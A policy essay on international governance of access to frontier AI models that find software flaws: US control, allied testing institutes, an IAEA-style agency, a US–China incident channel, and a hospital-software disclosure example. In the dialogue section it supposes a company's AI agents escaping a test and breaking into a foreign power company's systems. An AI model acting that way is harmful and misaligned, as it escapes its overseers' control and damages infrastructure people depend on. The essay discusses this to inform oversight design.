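American law applies to the companies, their staff and many of their data centres. If Anthropic ignored an order from the US government, officials could take it to court or stop its exports, whereas an international committee could only ask it to comply. The EU has binding powers over models on its market, but it would have trouble enforcing a decision about a model that a company uses only internally in California.

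Just Security, an American law and policy journal, challenges this argument by pointing out that the federal government refuses to regulate the most powerful AI companies but still depends on them. This leaves it exposed to a company it is openly in conflict with. Legal reach is less useful to a government that won't pass laws, though the June order shows that the US government can still act forcefully without a new law.

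A single government can also act faster than a group of them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the June order as the end of a 24-hour scramble. Amazon's chief executive had told Bessent that his researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, and by Friday afternoon the Commerce Department had acted. Forty governments could not have agreed on an order in that time. But Rasser says it remains unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims, and a slower process might have left time to check them.

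The best reason for keeping control in one country may be security, since every additional government is another target for spies. This argument is strong for a finding such as the cryptographic method, because anyone who reads it can pass it on. It is weaker for a model, because foreign partners can use a model that stays on Anthropic's computers without getting a copy, although they can still misuse it.

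American control also doesn't guarantee that a model stays in American hands. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that rated OpenAI and Anthropic at about the third of five levels on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. At that level, a company can resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states. If that rating is right, refusing access to Japan does little to keep the model from a determined Chinese intelligence service.

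### Why it might not

Access decisions are political even when the rule sounds technical. Suppose Anthropic's staff decide to give a model first to "credible defenders" of essential services. An American company might take these to be the large firms whose software American customers use, while a citizen of a small country might think first of that country's own cybersecurity agency.

If the staff decide to help only democracies, they have to say which governments qualify. They need a policy for an elected government that is dismantling its courts, and for a country where two groups both claim to be the government. They also have to be ready to refuse Russia or China after agreeing to help a smaller state. Under the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, a company should check whether its work could contribute to abuses. It therefore can't ignore these questions,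 even though nobody chose its staff to settle them.

This is a good argument against letting a company choose, and UN Today similarly complains that Glasswing had no government mandate or international oversight. But it doesn't show that American officials should choose instead. They have a mandate from American voters, but foreign patients and bank customers can't vote them out either. Hyperdimensional notes that the June preview of GPT-5.6 went only to US companies, so foreign defenders had to wait.

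Exclusion may also weaken American influence. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the export order signaled to foreign governments and companies that they should not build their future on American AI. Fortune (2026) described renewed European calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computers and data that a country controls itself. From August, a foreign agency could download GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test of writing exploits. The United States can delay its allies' access to such skills by some months, but doing so may cause years of mistrust.

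*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues, 2025) argues that "bridge powers", capable countries other than the United States and China, can build frontier models together and must do so to protect their sovereignty. The members could then decide who gets access to their own models and discover some dangerous capabilities themselves. They would still have no say over capabilities that Anthropic or OpenAI finds first, and adding a frontier developer would create another place from which a model could leak.

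### Agreements among testing institutes

Several governments have institutes like Britain's, and in 2024 they formed an international network to share methods. The network can't order a developer to do anything, but its members could agree to accept each other's test results. Rasser wants a US review agency, created by law, that would work with allies towards this mutual recognition. Developers then wouldn't have to repeat the same test in every country, and allies could contribute to assessments instead of reading about them afterwards.

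*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would give the institutes much more power. For models developed with more than a set amount of computing power, a network of institutes would oversee audits of the models, information security and company management, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. British or Canadian testers could then help pause the development of an American model.

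The United States would have to accept such power over its own companies, which seems unlikely under an administration that opposes binding rules at home. A threshold based on computing power could also miss abilities that come from later training, which uses less computing power. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 gained its hacking skills this way.

Countries without an institute would not be represented. "Chips for Peace", a framework published by Lawfare, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies regulate their own developers, coordinate with each other, and share the benefits of safe frontier AI with states that would otherwise miss out. Those states might get useful tools, but they would still depend on decisions made by others.

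### An international body with inspectors

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Each country would regulate its own developers, for example by requiring risk assessments, advance approval and reports on how data centres are used. The international agency would monitor these national systems and make them consistent.

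*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing to halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while letting people keep using current, safe systems. If the agreement worked, there would be fewer new capabilities to argue about, but the leading countries would have to give up much more.

The nuclear precedent offers limited encouragement, because an AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers themselves. The IAEA does most of its inspections in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. The British think tank Chatham House considers inspections of the leading AI powers politically untenable for now. The United States sees no reason to constrain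 its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home, and China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes.

Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run by counting chips and measuring electricity use, but they can't tell from this that the resulting model has found a weakness in an encryption method. For the agency to learn that, the law would have to require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and the agency would need staff who could test whether the reports were complete.

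### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

A channel like this could help in an emergency. If an American company's agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company's systems, the US government could quickly explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. Talks might also lead to shared expectations about which incidents to report. But nothing announced in September lets either country inspect the other's models or block a release, and no third country is part of the talks.

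### A flaw in hospital software

Suppose an American developer's unreleased model finds a flaw in patient-record software made by a Canadian company and used by hospitals in forty countries, including Britain, Kenya and China. Under any arrangement, the Canadian company should hear about the flaw first, as in ordinary coordinated disclosure. That makes it harder for an intelligence agency to keep the flaw for its own use, since the company will already be working to fix it.

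How many governments should get the details before the fix is ready is harder to say. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in that time. If n governments know, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-0.99^n$$

That is about 5% for five governments and 33% for forty. The forty could instead get a short warning without the details, so that their hospitals have staff ready to test and install an urgent update.

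| Arrangement | Who hears before the fix | Who hears with the fix | Who decides how long to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | The developer tells the maker and probably the US government, which may tell Britain | Everyone else, from the maker | The developer and the maker, perhaps under pressure from US officials |
| Allied institutes | The developer tells the maker and the US institute, which tells its partners; they alert their own cybersecurity agencies | Countries outside the group, from the maker | The members, if they have agreed a rule |
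| International body with a duty to report | The developer tells the maker and the body, which sends all forty countries a warning without details | All forty countries, from the maker and the body | The body |
| US–China channel | The developer tells the maker and the US government, which may tell Beijing | The other 38 countries, from the maker | The US government decides when Beijing hears |

No general rule currently sets the order in which companies tell others about a software flaw, so the order here is only a guess based on how the companies behaved in 2026. Kenya's hospitals would probably hear about a flaw last, when the software's maker published the update. The delay might not harm them if the update installed automatically, but if their staff had to install it by hand, attackers could study the fix and attack the hospitals before it was in place.

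An agreement among allied institutes would help Britain and Canada most. Their testers could check how easily someone could exploit the flaw and whether the same model finds similar ones. Kenya belongs to the existing network, so it could benefit if the agreement included every member, but an agreement limited to close intelligence partners would exclude it.

The international body would treat the forty countries most equally. But it would have to warn governments whose hackers might want to use the flaw, so the warning would have to be too vague to help those hackers find it. Belfield's agency, as he describes it, would monitor national regulation, so it might never hear about the flaw unless countries added the duty to report.

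The US–China channel is the least suited to this case because it is meant for incidents, and a flaw found in a test isn't one yet. If somebody used the flaw against hospitals in both countries, the channel could help the two governments avoid blaming each other.

If there is only a single flaw, telling the software's maker and warning forty agencies may be enough. But the maker would probably also want to run the model on the rest of its code, as would the makers of every other program those hospitals use, and the warnings would not give them access to the model. Unless an agreement also covered access, the model's developer would still decide who could use it, and the US government could still overrule the developer.
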